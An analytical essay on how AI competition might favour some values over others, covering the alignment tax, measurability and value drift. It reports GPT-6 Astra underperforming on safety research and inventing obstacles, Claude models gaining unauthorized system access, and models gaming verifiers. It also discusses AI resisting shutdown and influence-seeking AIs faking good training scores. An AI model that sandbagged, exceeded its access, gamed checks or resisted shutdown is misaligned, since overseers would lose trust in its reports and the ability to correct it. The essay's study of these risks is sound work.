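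Recklessness selects among final values when groups disagree about how bad a disaster would be. People who care about everyone now alive might refuse a 1 percent risk of extinction, while a machine that cared only about the number of paperclips in a billion years would accept it for a gain of slightly more than 1 percent. Usually the disaster would not happen, and the machine would keep the gain.

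### How bad would a Locust world be?

The name "Locust" makes the answer sound obvious, and Carlsmith came to regret using it for that reason. He points out that successful Locusts would not be mindless grey slime. They would have to build spaceships, solve new problems and outwit intelligent rivals, so they would probably keep learning and become extremely clever. (A member of his audience suggested that a clever machine could simply release a mindless blight in each galaxy. Carlsmith replied that the blight might not survive against clever opponents.)

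How much value a Locust world would contain depends on how closely the things people value are tied to the things that help an agent win. Consciousness may be the best candidate for such a tie. If any mind that can model itself and reflect on its own thoughts is conscious, a Locust world would contain a lot of consciousness. Carlsmith thinks this is an open question. He is less hopeful about pleasure, though it might be connected with getting what one wants. Cooperation can help those who practise it, but that gives Locusts no reason to be kind to the weak. Among things that are useful for winning, he finds missiles not very beautiful and factories only moderately so.

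A Locust world might at least be varied. Competitive strength doesn't always form a single ranking. One strategy can beat a second, which beats a third, which beats the first, and the winner can also depend on the environment. In Carlsmith's example, a shark beats a gorilla in water but loses on land. If no strategy is best everywhere, a Locust world could resemble a changing ecosystem more than a universe of identical paperclips.

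But conscious, varied creatures can still have terrible lives. A critic of Shulman's post worried that even the Eudaimonians' probes might suffer, since running out of energy might feel to them like starving to death. Shulman replied that engines, fuel and factories leave little room for computation, so the probes' experiences would probably matter little compared with those of the people the Eudaimonians create later. The same point is discouraging for Locusts, which never move on to creating people for their own sake. If they put most of their resources into fuel and machinery, even happy Locusts would have far less total wellbeing than the same galaxies could have supported.

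Carlsmith compares the question to how people feel about nature today, which some love and others find full of misery. He thinks unlimited competition could plausibly turn out very badly, and that this is reason enough for people not to simply let it happen.

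## Unequal access to aligned AI

Shulman's Eudaimonians keep up with the Locusts because their probes obey them. Each probe carries an AI, so the Eudaimonians' disadvantage stays tiny only if an AI that serves happiness is about as easy to build as one that serves expansion. If it is much harder to build, the Eudaimonians will fall behind long before anyone consumes a galaxy's resources.

### Labour, values and what the values are about

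Most people work for a living and spend much of what they earn on themselves, so the same person does the work, directs it by their own values and benefits from it. These roles are separate in Carlsmith's example of parents who hire a guard for their children, and advanced AI could separate them almost completely. He describes a future in which everyone has an extremely capable AI assistant, though he finds this future strange and thinks the idea has many problems. The assistant earns money, protects its owner and fights her wars. It gives her what it gains, and she spends it, away from the competition, on things that would never earn back the money spent on them, such as amateur string quartets.

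An owner of capital doesn't need any skill to keep her share. If she owns a thousandth of the world's capital and her AI assistant is as capable as everyone else's, she can expect to keep about a thousandth. But someone whose only asset is his labour has nothing for an assistant to invest, and once machines undercut his wages, he depends on what others give him. This difference amounts to selection on final values only if workers and owners tend to want different things.

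### If AI could want only paperclips

The strategy-stealing argument assumes that AI delegates want what their owners want, or at least act as if they did. Suppose developers could build a highly capable AI that wanted paperclips, but didn't know how to build one that wanted anything else. Then only people who loved paperclips could use it. Everyone else might see exactly how it got rich but be unable to do the same. Christiano considers the difficulty of aligning AI the most important way his strategy-stealing assumption could fail.

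The change could be fast. Suppose people own 99 percent of resources and a paperclip AI owns the rest. People have no advanced AI of their own, so their wealth grows at 3 percent a year while the paperclip AI's grows at 30 percent, both compounded continuously. After 20 years people are about 1.8 times as rich as they were, but they hold only 31 percent of the total. After 30 years they hold about 3 percent.

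People could try hiring the paperclip AI to manage an orchestra fund. It might do so for a tenth of the profits, which it would spend on its own goals. At a 30 percent annual return, the fund would grow at 27 percent a year. A paperclip lover would pay no fee, because the AI already wants what he wants, and after a century he would be about 10 times as rich as an orchestra lover who started with the same amount. The AI would also keep to its contract only as long as cheating didn't benefit it, and if it could outwit the courts, it would lack the fear of legal action that gives human fund managers a reason to be honest.

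Christiano thinks competitive pressure is, in a sense, the only reason there is a problem, because people with perfectly secure property could decline to use AI and live quietly on their own land. Their share of all resources would still shrink as others claimed the rest, so opting out suits someone who wants a pleasant life better than someone who wants a universe full of happy people.

### The alignment tax

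In practice, alignment may be possible but costly. The EA Forum's *alignment tax* entry defines the tax as the additional cost of making AI aligned, relative to unaligned AI. This cost can be in money, time or performance. According to markovial and Dakara, in the best case the tax is zero, so nobody has a reason to deploy an unaligned system. In the worst case, aligning a system destroys all its performance, so people must choose between unaligned AI and no AI, as in the paperclip example.

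As with any handicap, the effect on long-run shares depends on whether people pay the tax once or every year. Suppose two groups start with equal wealth, and one has to wait a year longer than the other for AI it can trust. If AI makes wealth grow at 30 percent a year and the waiting group doesn't grow at all in the meantime, the other group becomes richer by a factor of

e^(0.30 × 1) ≈ 1.35

Both groups then grow at the same rate, so the factor never changes. If alignment instead lowers a group's growth by one percentage point a year, the factor after t years is

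e^(0.01 × t)

| Years | Gap from a one-year delay | Gap from one point less growth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1.35 | 1.11 |
| 30 | 1.35 | 1.35 |
| 100 | 1.35 | 2.7 |
| 1,000 | 1.35 | about 22,000 |

A group that starts with 99 percent of resources has 98.7 percent after a one-year delay and keeps that share from then on. The slower growth rate eventually reduces its share to almost nothing, although the delay looks like the bigger problem for the first 30 years.

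A delay that recurs with every new generation of AI amounts to a lower growth rate. In November 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced both a one-time delay and a recurring one. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the company put off the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. At 30 percent growth, a single six-week delay means a loss of about 3.5 percent. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using newly trained AI to research future models.

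That wait sounds trivial. But suppose a company would otherwise produce a new generation every six months, and the wait pushes each one back by two weeks. Its growth falls from 30 percent a year to about 27.9 percent, and after a century a rival that didn't wait is more than eight times as rich. (The real cost could be much lower, since staff can do other useful work during the two weeks.)

These sums may understate the loss from a delay in a close race. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called six weeks "substantial" because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If whoever comes first gains something latecomers can't recover, a short delay can lose much more than the growth missed in that time, as it did for the Eudaimonians who stopped to think before launching.

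According to the EA Forum entry, Christiano distinguishes two responses to the tax. People can find ways to bear it, for instance by persuading developers or helping them coordinate, or researchers can reduce it by making AI easier to align. Amodei wants governments to block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Such a rule would barely affect developers' shares if it slowed them all equally, but if it bound only some countries, it would put the more cautious ones at a disadvantage.

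Developers may also have access to delegates that nobody else can use. Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models and, according to Scripps News, also delayed internal launches. A company that kept a powerful model for itself could use it to get richer while its customers used an older one. That would give the owners' values more influence, even if the model could have served anyone's values equally well.

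### Can a deferential AI keep up?

Dai's objection that a deferential AI will carry out its user's mistakes applies even if the AI is perfectly loyal. Christiano hoped to build corrigible AI, which roughly means AI that accepts correction and keeps its user informed and in control. Dai saw a "fundamental tension" between this kind of deference and long-run success.

Dai asked what would happen if the user did not notice that a resource was valuable. An unaligned AI might quietly acquire a strategic location, a good reputation, or a technology that takes decades to develop. Christiano answered that if the user expected other agents' resources to prove more useful than her own, her AI would serve her better by copying them.

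Dai replied with a chess example. A person playing against a superhuman machine may know that it is taking better positions and still be unable to stop it. Her only hope is to hand every move to an AI that plays to win, whatever she thinks of them.

Dai also accused Christiano of using "short-term preferences" in two senses, a narrow one when arguing for safety and a broad one when arguing for competitiveness. Some of Christiano's earlier writing used the narrow sense, describing an AI that learns modest aims, such as scheduling an appointment for Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone. An AI like this sounds safe, but it won't outmanoeuvre a superhuman investor. An AI told to gain flexible influence might, but it would need far more freedom.

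Christiano replied that the modest systems were only a step in training. The AI that people used would learn from an even smarter one, and its view of which resources were useful would reflect everything that unaligned AIs knew. It would serve the user's "preferences-on-reflection", meaning what she really wanted rather than what she would say if asked now. She might not be able to tell whether she was still in control, so an AI that cared about keeping her in control couldn't rely only on her present opinion.

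This answers the chess example, because the player can let a machine choose her moves and still keep the prize. Loyalty doesn't prevent a machine from planning as well as its rivals, as long as it understands that its owner wants to end up with resources she can control.

But an AI that follows what its user would want on reflection is also harder to supervise. Another commenter, Issa Rice, pointed out that people change their minds when they reflect, so an AI that obeyed the reflective user might displease the actual one. Dai added that "corrigible" originally described an AI that lets its makers correct it or switch it off. An AI might resist being switched off if it believed its user would, on reflection, want it to keep running. It could be wrong about what she would want, and she would have no easy way to check.

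Christiano accepted that developers might want to make AI corrigible in all cases for robustness, even where people wouldn't prefer this on reflection. He also agreed that the main way the plan could go wrong was failing to make the AI try to do the right thing. Dai has therefore identified a probable source of the alignment tax, though he hasn't shown that an aligned AI must lose. An owner who blocks every plan she doesn't understand gives up some good plans, as Christiano has said. If this lowered her return from 10 percent to 9, she would be paying the annual tax that costs a factor of 2.7 over a century. She could avoid the tax by approving every plan, but then she would depend entirely on the AI being aligned.

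### How well can developers align current systems?

Some alignment methods reduce measured capability only slightly. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tests a method that tries to instil good behaviour during a model's initial training, and finds that it lowers average scores on capability tests by 2 to 4 percentage points. Knowledge and instruction-following hardly changed, but some reasoning scores fell. The paper does not measure how much the scores would have varied by chance, because training was too expensive.

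A one-point difference in test scores doesn't necessarily mean a one-point difference in economic growth. Suppose, though, that an aligned delegate were permanently 3 percent less productive, so that its owner earned 9.7 percent a year while rivals earned 10 percent. After a century, her wealth would be behind theirs by a factor of about 1.35, the same as after the one-year delay.

AI could also reduce the resources needed for alignment. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, flattery and compliance with disguised harmful requests. The agents invented training methods and tested them on small open models, and an automated check disqualified methods that significantly damaged the models' mathematics, general knowledge or instruction-following. For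 all ten failures, the best method also improved behaviour on a test the agents hadn't seen, and the improvement carried over to larger models.

In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of a slightly more capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, and with only about 2,400 training examples, Sonnet 5 raised the model's score on a set of behavioural audits to 65 percent. The released version, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72 percent. If each generation could align the next with this little time and data, the tax might stay low. However, the early version had already received some alignment training, and the experiment covered only the ten failures. Chen and colleagues also didn't test whether the gains would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

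The evidence from finished models is mixed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published on 24 July, rates the alignment risk of Claude Fable 5, the company's most capable generally available model, as very low, and reports no new concerning alignment properties in Opus 5. Six days later, the company disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to other organisations' systems. It had found them by scanning roughly 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests in which it thought the models might have reached the internet. The scan missed some transcripts, and in August the company found a fourth incident, from January. An owner needs to know when a delegate has exceeded its instructions, and here the developer took months to find out. The incidents do not prove that the models wanted power for themselves.

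OpenAI faced a more direct choice between competitiveness and control. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the company held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorized behaviour. Persistence is useful in a delegate that has to compete, so holding back the model is a good example of an alignment tax.

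GPT-6 Astra, an earlier model, put less effort into safety research than into other work. *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes an OpenAI evaluation that gave the model matched coding tasks under different descriptions. The model completed about 10 percent of the items on a hidden checklist when the work was described as safety research and about 16 percent when it was described as improving AI capabilities. On real safety tasks, the model had abandoned working solutions and reported obstacles that didn't exist. In most of these sessions its written reasoning contained no obvious decision to underperform, and OpenAI's monitors didn't flag the behaviour as misalignment.

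Marcus Williams, whom thezvi also quotes, said there was no evidence that the underperformance was strategic. He thought the model might consider such tasks suspicious but be unwilling to refuse openly. The motive matters less to the alignment tax than the underperformance itself. If AI does most research and is worse at aligning its successors than at making them more powerful, developers who insist on alignment will have to wait longer.

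They might also stop waiting too soon. Aleksandr Bowkis and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that AIs doing alignment research could make systematic errors that neither people nor other AIs notice, even if they aren't trying to sabotage the work. Developers would then believe they had aligned the next model when they hadn't. Their delegates might compete extremely well while the owners' values lost ground, because the owners would no longer control the wealth.

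Chen and colleagues avoided much of this problem in their experiments by using failures that are easy to test for, and each attempt took only about half an hour of training. They expect harder failures to appear only when AI works on a task for days, so finding and fixing them could require many long runs. Alignment might then improve more slowly than capability, for which feedback is easier to get. Developers would then have to wait longer with each generation to keep their systems aligned, so the alignment tax would keep rising.

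## Values that are easier to specify, measure or spread

Even if developers learn to align AI, so that every AI delegate sincerely tries to do what its owner wants, AI may still serve some owners better than others. A delegate that builds statues in a desert can count them in satellite photographs, while one that runs an orchestra can count ticket sales but will find it harder to judge whether the music is good. If AI systems are better at pursuing things they can count, people who want those things will get more out of the same resources, and may end up with more resources as well.

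### Writing goals down, checking them and arguing for them

It can take more work to specify a complicated goal than a simple one, to check progress towards it, and to persuade other people to support it.

Most of the work of specifying a value has to be done only once. Nobody can yet write down a full definition of a good life, but if somebody did, copying it would take almost no effort. Until then, an owner can have her delegate gather resources and wait for orders, as Shulman's probes do.

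A delegate can choose between plans only as well as it can tell good ones from bad ones, so checking plans uses resources every time it chooses. If this slows the growth of its owner's wealth, the loss compounds.

Persuasion, like value drift, isn't selection in the strict sense, but someone whose values are dying out may not care about the distinction.

### Hubinger's test of neutrality

Hubinger proposed a way to measure such favouritism in *Impact measurement and value-neutrality verification* (2019). Take the part of an AI that searches for good plans, and imagine giving it to people with many different objectives. It is value-neutral if this doesn't shift resources or success from some objectives to others. For an objective U, let F(U) be the plan the AI produces when told to pursue U, and let V_U be how well a plan is expected to turn out by U's own standards. The measure is

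N = standard deviation, over all U, of [V_U(F(U)) − V_U(doing nothing)]

If every objective benefits equally, N is zero.

A commenter noticed that some goals are hopeless. An AI might produce many paperclips for one person and no perpetual motion machines for another, and N would be large even though the AI favoured neither of them. In 2020 Hubinger suggested a measure that partly avoids this, by grading each plan against the other possible plans. Rank all possible plans by how well they serve U, and pick one at random from the top fraction q. Let q* be the largest fraction for which this random pick does at least as well as the AI. (Hubinger wrote "smallest", but picking from a smaller top fraction never does worse.) The AI's optimisation power for U is then

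opt_U = −log₂ q*

An AI that does as well as a random pick from the best 1 in 1,024 plans has 10 bits of optimisation power, and each further bit halves that fraction. Hubinger calls an AI, or a method of training one, compatible with strategy-stealing if its optimisation power varies little across the goals people might want to give it. This measure still has trouble with a goal like perpetual motion, because all plans fail equally and ranking them is meaningless. The result also depends on how much weight each plan gets before the ranking, and Hubinger would give simple plans more.

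His example is an AI that does whatever Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, tells it to do. Pichai wants Google to make money, his family to be safe and the world to be in good shape. If the AI is much better at making money than at serving his other values, he may give it more and more resources for that purpose without realising that those other values will lose out. Competition with companies that use similar AI could also force him to do this. So selection can take place among one person's values. If everyone uses copies of the same AI, all the copies will have the same bias.

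Someone asked Hubinger why people couldn't tell the AI not to push too hard on the goals it understands until it has worked out the others. That might work for Pichai if he had no competitors, but waiting would put him at a disadvantage if he had any.

Hubinger hoped that developers could eventually verify neutrality by looking inside a model to separate its search procedure from its objective, then checking that the procedure was neutral and the objective was right. An AI could then use a strategy that was hard to justify to a human overseer, as long as it could show that the strategy was neutral. One critic doubted that anyone could separate the two parts cleanly, or that it makes sense to call a search procedure neutral without specifying its environment. Another worried that a deceptive model could fake a good result. Hubinger replied that the test examines the model's internal algorithm,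 not its output, but he admitted that a model that plans beyond its current task might still fake the result.

### The best of 1,000 plans

A simple calculation shows how much a good indicator is worth. Suppose a delegate compares 1,000 plans and picks the one with the highest score on some indicator. Write M for a plan's score and G for its true value to the owner, both in standard deviations from the average. If both follow a bell curve and their correlation is ρ, plans with score M have an average true value of ρ × M. Therefore

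expected gain = ρ × (expected highest score)

The highest of 1,000 scores is about 3.2 standard deviations above average. The owner gains the full 3.2 if the indicator tracks the goal perfectly, but only 1.6 if the correlation is 0.5.

| Plans compared | Gain with a perfect indicator | Gain with a correlation of 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 2.4 |

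In Hubinger's units, a delegate that compares 1,000 plans has about 9.3 bits of optimisation power with the perfect indicator and 2.9 with the poor one. With the poor indicator, it would have to compare more than 10 billion plans to reach 9.3 bits. The gap widens as delegates get better at searching, so cheaper computation helps the statue builder more than the orchestra lover.

Real indicators can be worse than this, because people and machines can fake them. Suppose one in every 1,000 plans fakes the indicator and scores higher than every honest plan. A delegate that compares 10 plans will pick a fake about 1 percent of the time. One that compares 1,000 will pick a fake about 63 percent of the time, and one that compares a million will almost always pick one. If the fakes are worthless, searching harder leaves the owner worse off.

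### Are AI systems better at goals that a program can check?

Developers have reasons to prefer goals that are easy to measure. Much recent progress in AI comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. A reward is verifiable if a program can compute it, for instance by running tests on code. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, notes that these programs cost almost nothing to run and give the same score every time, and it advises developers to make tasks verifiable whenever they can. *Good Benchmarks* (2026) tells designers of AI tests to reject tasks with subjective grading, such as "make this game more fun". This advice is sensible for each designer, but if everyone follows it, making games fun will get less attention than making them work correctly.

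According to *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), writing suffers from this problem, because models optimised without a reliable check tend to produce fluent but low-quality text.

But a controlled comparison by Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, complicates the story. They trained small language models with the same method and the same number of prompts, changing only what the prompts were about and what earned the reward. Some runs used maths problems and a program that checked the final answer. Others used open-ended chat requests and a reward model, which is a second AI that has learned from human preferences to score whole replies. These are the results for a model with 4 billion parameters:

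| Training | Maths problems solved | Win rate in open-ended chat |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 71.6% | 4.3% |
| Maths, checked by a program | 79.8% | 29.9% |
| Chat, scored by a reward model | 79.2% | 61.2% |

Training on chat improved the model's maths almost as much as training on maths did, even though the reward model was never given a correct answer. So goals that need judgement don't have to lose out to goals that a program can check. But the model trained on program-checked tasks did far worse at chat, so a developer who trained only on such tasks would get a delegate that was much weaker at work that needs judgement.

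Yin and colleagues used another AI to judge the chat replies. A second AI judge gave much lower win rates, 21.9 percent against 8.9, but ranked the two methods in the same order. Their experiments covered only small models and single replies. It is fairly easy to find out which of two replies people prefer if someone pays for enough comparisons, but much harder to find out whether a reply improves someone's life, and no reward model trained on preferences measures that directly.

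Other researchers are trying to reduce the human effort needed to judge a model's work. *Writing-Zero* (2025) trains a model to critique and compare pieces of creative writing, then uses its judgements as rewards. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of drafts against criteria that changed during training, so that the model couldn't learn to exploit a fixed list. They needed no new human ratings, and human judges preferred the trained model's creative writing to the original model's 70.5 percent of the time.

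Some of what people want may remain hard to put into words. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026) collected 317 million human judgements of 2.8 million texts and tried to predict them with programs, with written criteria, and with models that learned directly from the judgements. The programs and written criteria missed something in every field, including mathematics and software engineering. The gap for written criteria was among the largest in creative writing and peer review, and it widened as more people took part in a judgement. This suggests that it would be hard to write down what a whole society values.

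Checkable goals also have a problem, which is that a model can learn to pass the check without doing the task. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) describes models that had to find a general rule behind some examples. Those trained with verifiable rewards stopped looking for the rule and found answers that passed the check without one. Requiring each answer to also pass in a logically equivalent version of the task eliminated the shortcut in training. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) reviews conflicting evidence on how much errors in the checks matter. In one study, models trained with up to 20 percent noise in the checks performed within one point of those trained without noise. Other studies found that systematic errors could stall training or make it collapse. This fits the example of the fake plans, since random mistakes tend to average out over many attempts, while a model can learn to exploit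 a consistent one.

### Money is easy to count whatever it is for

A defender of the strategy-stealing argument can accept all of this and still deny that countable values will take over. Money and energy are equally measurable whatever their owner wants them for. While the orchestra lover and the statue builder are both saving, their delegates can compare investments equally well, because both can judge them by the bank balance. The difficulty of measuring what the orchestra lover values becomes a problem only when she starts spending.

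Suppose each of them owns half of all wealth and they invest equally well for a century. Her delegate then turns money into music half as efficiently as his turns it into statues. She gets half the music she could have had, which is a serious loss, but she kept her half of the wealth until she spent it. By this argument, poor measurement reduces what a share of wealth can achieve, but not the size of the share.

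The argument is weaker if gaining resources also takes judgement. Christiano imagines a company that makes every decision by A/B testing, showing different versions of something to different customers and keeping whichever scores better. The company would use up everything it couldn't measure, so its code would become impossible to maintain, its customers would lose patience, and its research would stop. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) rates job tasks from 1 to 10 by how easily the work can be checked. A 10 means that a program can check it, and a 1 means that only rare experts can judge it and they disagree. Making a large fortune probably takes work from both ends of this scale.

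Research is a good example, since a company that wants better technology has to guess which experiments are worth running. *TasteVal* (2026) compares this "research taste" in AI systems and human experts, using programs to score the experiments' results. So a skill can need judgement even when its results can be checked, and developers may be able to train it if those results come quickly. It is harder to see how they would train an AI to choose allies whose loyalty will matter in thirty years.

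Even so, these difficulties affect the orchestra lover and the statue builder equally, since both need good technology and loyal allies. Competition would select between them only if one person's final values made that person a better judge of technology and allies, and there is no obvious reason why they would.

The worrying competitor is an AI with its own goals, which can act on everything it knows, including hunches about allies that it could never justify to a human. A human owner who approves only plans she can check must do without such hunches, which is one source of the alignment tax. Christiano also points out that for people to do well, AI must be able to pursue human flourishing in particular, whereas a dangerous rival could arise if AI can pursue even one long-term goal that benefits from gaining influence.

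Having a measurable goal doesn't guarantee success either. Suppose a miser cares only about the number on his bank statement. A dishonest manager could satisfy him by printing larger numbers while keeping the money, and the miser's share of the world's resources would fall to nothing.

### Getting what can be measured

*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes a whole society with something like the miser's problem. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many kinds of persuasion and see which work, but trial and error isn't enough to help Bob decide whether Alice would create the kind of society he wants. Similarly, it's already easier to reduce reported crime than to prevent crime, and easier to increase one's wealth on paper than one's effective control over resources. Christiano expects machine learning to widen these gaps because it can search through so many strategies,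 as a delegate does when it compares a million plans instead of ten.

In his story, people try to use this power by having AI pursue measurable indicators of what they care about. Companies make profits, eventually by manipulating customers and capturing regulators. Police forces make people feel safer, eventually by hiding their own failures and suppressing complaints. For a while people notice and choose better indicators. Later the system becomes too complicated for them to correct, and they have to leave the corrections to AI that is also pursuing something measurable. States that slow down fall behind. People may never all agree that things have gone wrong.

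The investors in this story count against the argument about money. They own shares in increasingly profitable companies and sometimes try to use the profits to change the world, but their advisers manipulate them into thinking they have succeeded. Their share of wealth hasn't fallen on paper, but if they can't tell what happens when they spend it, it no longer serves their values, and the third premise of the strategy-stealing argument fails.

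The second half of Christiano's essay suggests that AIs that seek influence might benefit from poor measurement. Training tries out a huge number of behaviors and keeps those that score well. An AI that wanted influence for its own sake would have a good reason to score well, because that is how an AI gets influence. If developers then gave more power to systems that seemed nice, seeming nice would become the best strategy for every influence-seeking AI. Christiano doesn't know how often training would produce influence-seeking AIs. If it often did, poor measurement would select for values that no owner had chosen.

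*Critiquing "What failure looks like"* questions whether the first half of that story is likely enough to worry about, though its author doesn't consider any of the objections decisive. One reason for doubt is that investors who distrust their AI advisers can pay other AI systems to investigate them. The story requires manipulation to improve faster than people's ability to detect it. That could happen, but the work on training models to judge writing suggests that measurement will improve too.

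Institutions can go wrong without AI. In his essay on the strategy-stealing assumption, Christiano worried that they might drift towards pursuing generalised versions of their short-term metrics. Suppose a foundation funds orchestras according to their ticket sales. Orchestras that play film music fill their halls and expand, and their managers go on to run the foundation. A century later, the foundation may be rich and good at selling tickets, but have nobody left who remembers that its founder loved difficult string quartets. A statue fund that counts statues is less likely to drift this way, because its metric is close to what its founder wanted.

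### Values that are easy to argue for

Christiano also listed asymmetric persuasion among the ways his assumption could fail. While people still own resources and make important decisions, values that are easy to argue for have an advantage. Suppose the followers of a simple creed own 10 percent of all wealth, and each year they convert the owners of 0.5 percent of the rest. If nobody leaves, the creed controls about 45 percent after a century, even though its followers' investments do no better than anyone else's.

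Rivals can copy some of the methods used to spread a value, such as hiring equally good writers and knocking on as many doors. But if the case for their own values takes a whole book, they will have to shorten it, and people may then adopt the short version instead. For example, an orchestra lover who campaigned for "more music" might attract many followers who wanted loudspeakers on every street corner.

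Some values spread because there are good reasons for them, and few people would object to that. But persuasion is much easier to measure than good reasoning, because anyone can count how many people changed their minds. AI may therefore become very good at persuading people long before it is good at helping them think. This would help persuasive but mistaken values spread, even if nobody set out to manipulate people.

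People could try to protect themselves by working out what they want away from outside persuasion while their AI delegates compete for resources. They would need to filter out manipulation without filtering out good arguments, and they would probably rely on an AI to tell the two apart.

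## The cost of passing goals on intact

Competition seems to favour people who value hard work over people who value pleasure. A pleasure lover with enough self-control can plan to work now and enjoy herself later, but this assumes that her later self, or her heirs, will still want pleasure, and that ensuring this costs nothing. An AI delegate that competes for centuries will have to replace itself many times as better designs appear, and each replacement might want something slightly different. An owner who cares what the successors want can pay to check each one before it takes over, but a rival who doesn't care can put that money into growth.

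### Careful and careless families

Suppose two families start with equal wealth, which grows at rate g, and the founders of both love orchestras. The careful family spends enough on fidelity to keep its goals fixed, which lowers its growth by c. The careless family spends nothing on fidelity, so each year a fraction m of its orchestra money passes to heirs who want something else. The growth rates are then

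careful family's wealth, all of it for orchestras: g − c

careless family's wealth: g

careless family's wealth that is still for orchestras: g − m

A founder who cares only about orchestras should pay for fidelity whenever c is smaller than m. With c at 0.1 percent a year and m at 1 percent, this happens:

| Years | Careful family's share of all wealth | Careless family's share | Part of the careless family's share still for orchestras |
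| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 47.5% | 52.5% | 19% |
| 1,000 | 27% | 73% | 0.003% |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | 99.995% | practically none |

After a thousand years, the careful family has about 8,000 times as much money for orchestras as the other family, so its founders chose well. But it owns only 27 percent of all wealth, and its share keeps falling. The ratio of the two families' orchestra money depends on the difference between m and c, while the careful family's share of total wealth depends on c alone. A careful family of statue builders would lose share just as quickly, so competition here penalises caring about what one's heirs want, whatever that is.

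Even a devoted founder usually wouldn't pay for perfect fidelity to her goals. Suppose that without checks, 1 percent of her family's wealth leaks to other goals each year, and that each 0.05 percentage points of annual growth spent on checks halves the leak. Spending 0.2 points reduces the leak to about 0.06, for a combined loss of 0.26 points a year. Another round of checks would cost 0.05 points and save only 0.03, so she should stop there. Even under this plan, the best available to her, nearly half of the family's wealth would serve something other than orchestras after a thousand years.

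### Who has won?

The careless family ends up with almost everything, but its founders don't get what they wanted, so it is odd to call this a victory for their values. If the heirs change their minds at random, the family's final mix of values depends on which values minds like theirs tend to drift towards. Suppose heirs holding 1 percent of the family's wealth change their values each year, and those holding a thousandth of that 1 percent come to love orchestras. Eventually about a thousandth of the family's wealth will go to orchestras, whether its founders loved music or hated it.

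Drift also produces new variation in values for selection to act on. Some heirs will happen to want powerful successors of any kind, and they will need to check very little, because almost any capable successor will satisfy them. Over a long time, this desire could displace the others. A lineage that wanted only to have many influential descendants would be close to a Locust, and its values could then stay the same forever, because competition would no longer favor changing them.

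Less extreme values can gain from being broad too. If four-fifths of the heirs who lose interest in string quartets still love some kind of music, a leak of 1 percent a year from quartets is a leak of only 0.2 percent a year from music. After a thousand years without checks, 13.5 percent of a music lover's fortune would still go to music, while almost none of a quartet lover's would go to quartets. This is selection on final values in the strict sense if the quartet lover has to pay for checks that the music lover doesn't need.

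### Human generations

In *Machine intelligence and capital* (2014), Christiano observed that the distribution of wealth a thousand years ago has had little predictable effect on the world today. He attributed this mainly to the kind of value drift he had described a year earlier. The most important resources are people, and if 1 percent of them share his values now, 1 percent of their children may not. Over time, society seems to approach a balance that hardly depends on what any one generation decided.

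Owning capital doesn't solve the problem. By Christiano's figures, someone who owns 1 percent of the world's capital collects only about 0.3 percent of world output, because most output goes to workers as wages. Governments may tax away much of the owner's share. After the owner dies, someone who shares his values has to manage the capital, and each new manager's values will differ from those of the last.

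Human values can be lost very quickly. If four-fifths of a Quiverfull family's children leave the church within a 25-year generation, the loss rate m is about 6.4 percent a year. Parents who care only about keeping their children in the church should accept almost any loss of income to do so, which may help to explain why some sects discourage university attendance.

People also pay to protect their values from their own future selves. A 25-year-old who fears that she will stop caring about orchestras might give her savings away now instead of at 50. At a return of 5 percent, she could have given 3.5 times as much by waiting, so this makes sense only if she has at least a 71 percent chance of losing interest. (If she also learns more about orchestras in the meantime, the chance has to be higher still.)

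Christiano thought machines could solve most of this problem. If 1 percent of machines shared his values and owned 1 percent of resources, the same could be true of the next generation. The owner of 1 percent of the machines would also collect 1 percent of what machines earn. Once technology was stable enough, one manager, or copies of it, could stay in charge indefinitely. He called this plausible but very far from certain. Stable technology matters a great deal in the model because c might fall to almost nothing once nobody has a reason to change the design. The careless family's lead would then stop growing.

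### Copying a goal for a billion years

In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argued that AI as capable as humans would let an institution pursue fixed goals for millions or even trillions of years. A computer can store a complex set of values, or a whole mind that holds them, and can correct errors in the copy. They thought only a worldwide catastrophe or deliberate action could then interrupt such an institution.

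A commenter asked how much storage this would take, and Finnveden estimated it for a petabyte (a million gigabytes) of data. He used a published failure rate for computer memory of about 1.5 errors per hundred billion bits a day. At that rate, a single bit has a 0.4 percent chance of lasting a billion years. If the computer stores every bit three times and resets all three copies to the majority value once a day, two copies have to fail on the same day to cause an error. The petabyte would still have more than a million errors after a billion years. With five copies of every bit, it has a 99.99 percent chance of surviving intact.

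Earthquakes and careless staff could destroy a whole site, so Finnveden spread the copies across five sites. If each site has a 0.1 percent chance of failing on any day, and its owners replace it within a day, there is a 99.96 percent chance that all five will never fail on the same day during the billion years. Keeping five copies at each site takes 25 times the original storage. The estimate assumes that sites fail independently, so it doesn't cover a war that hits all of them at once.

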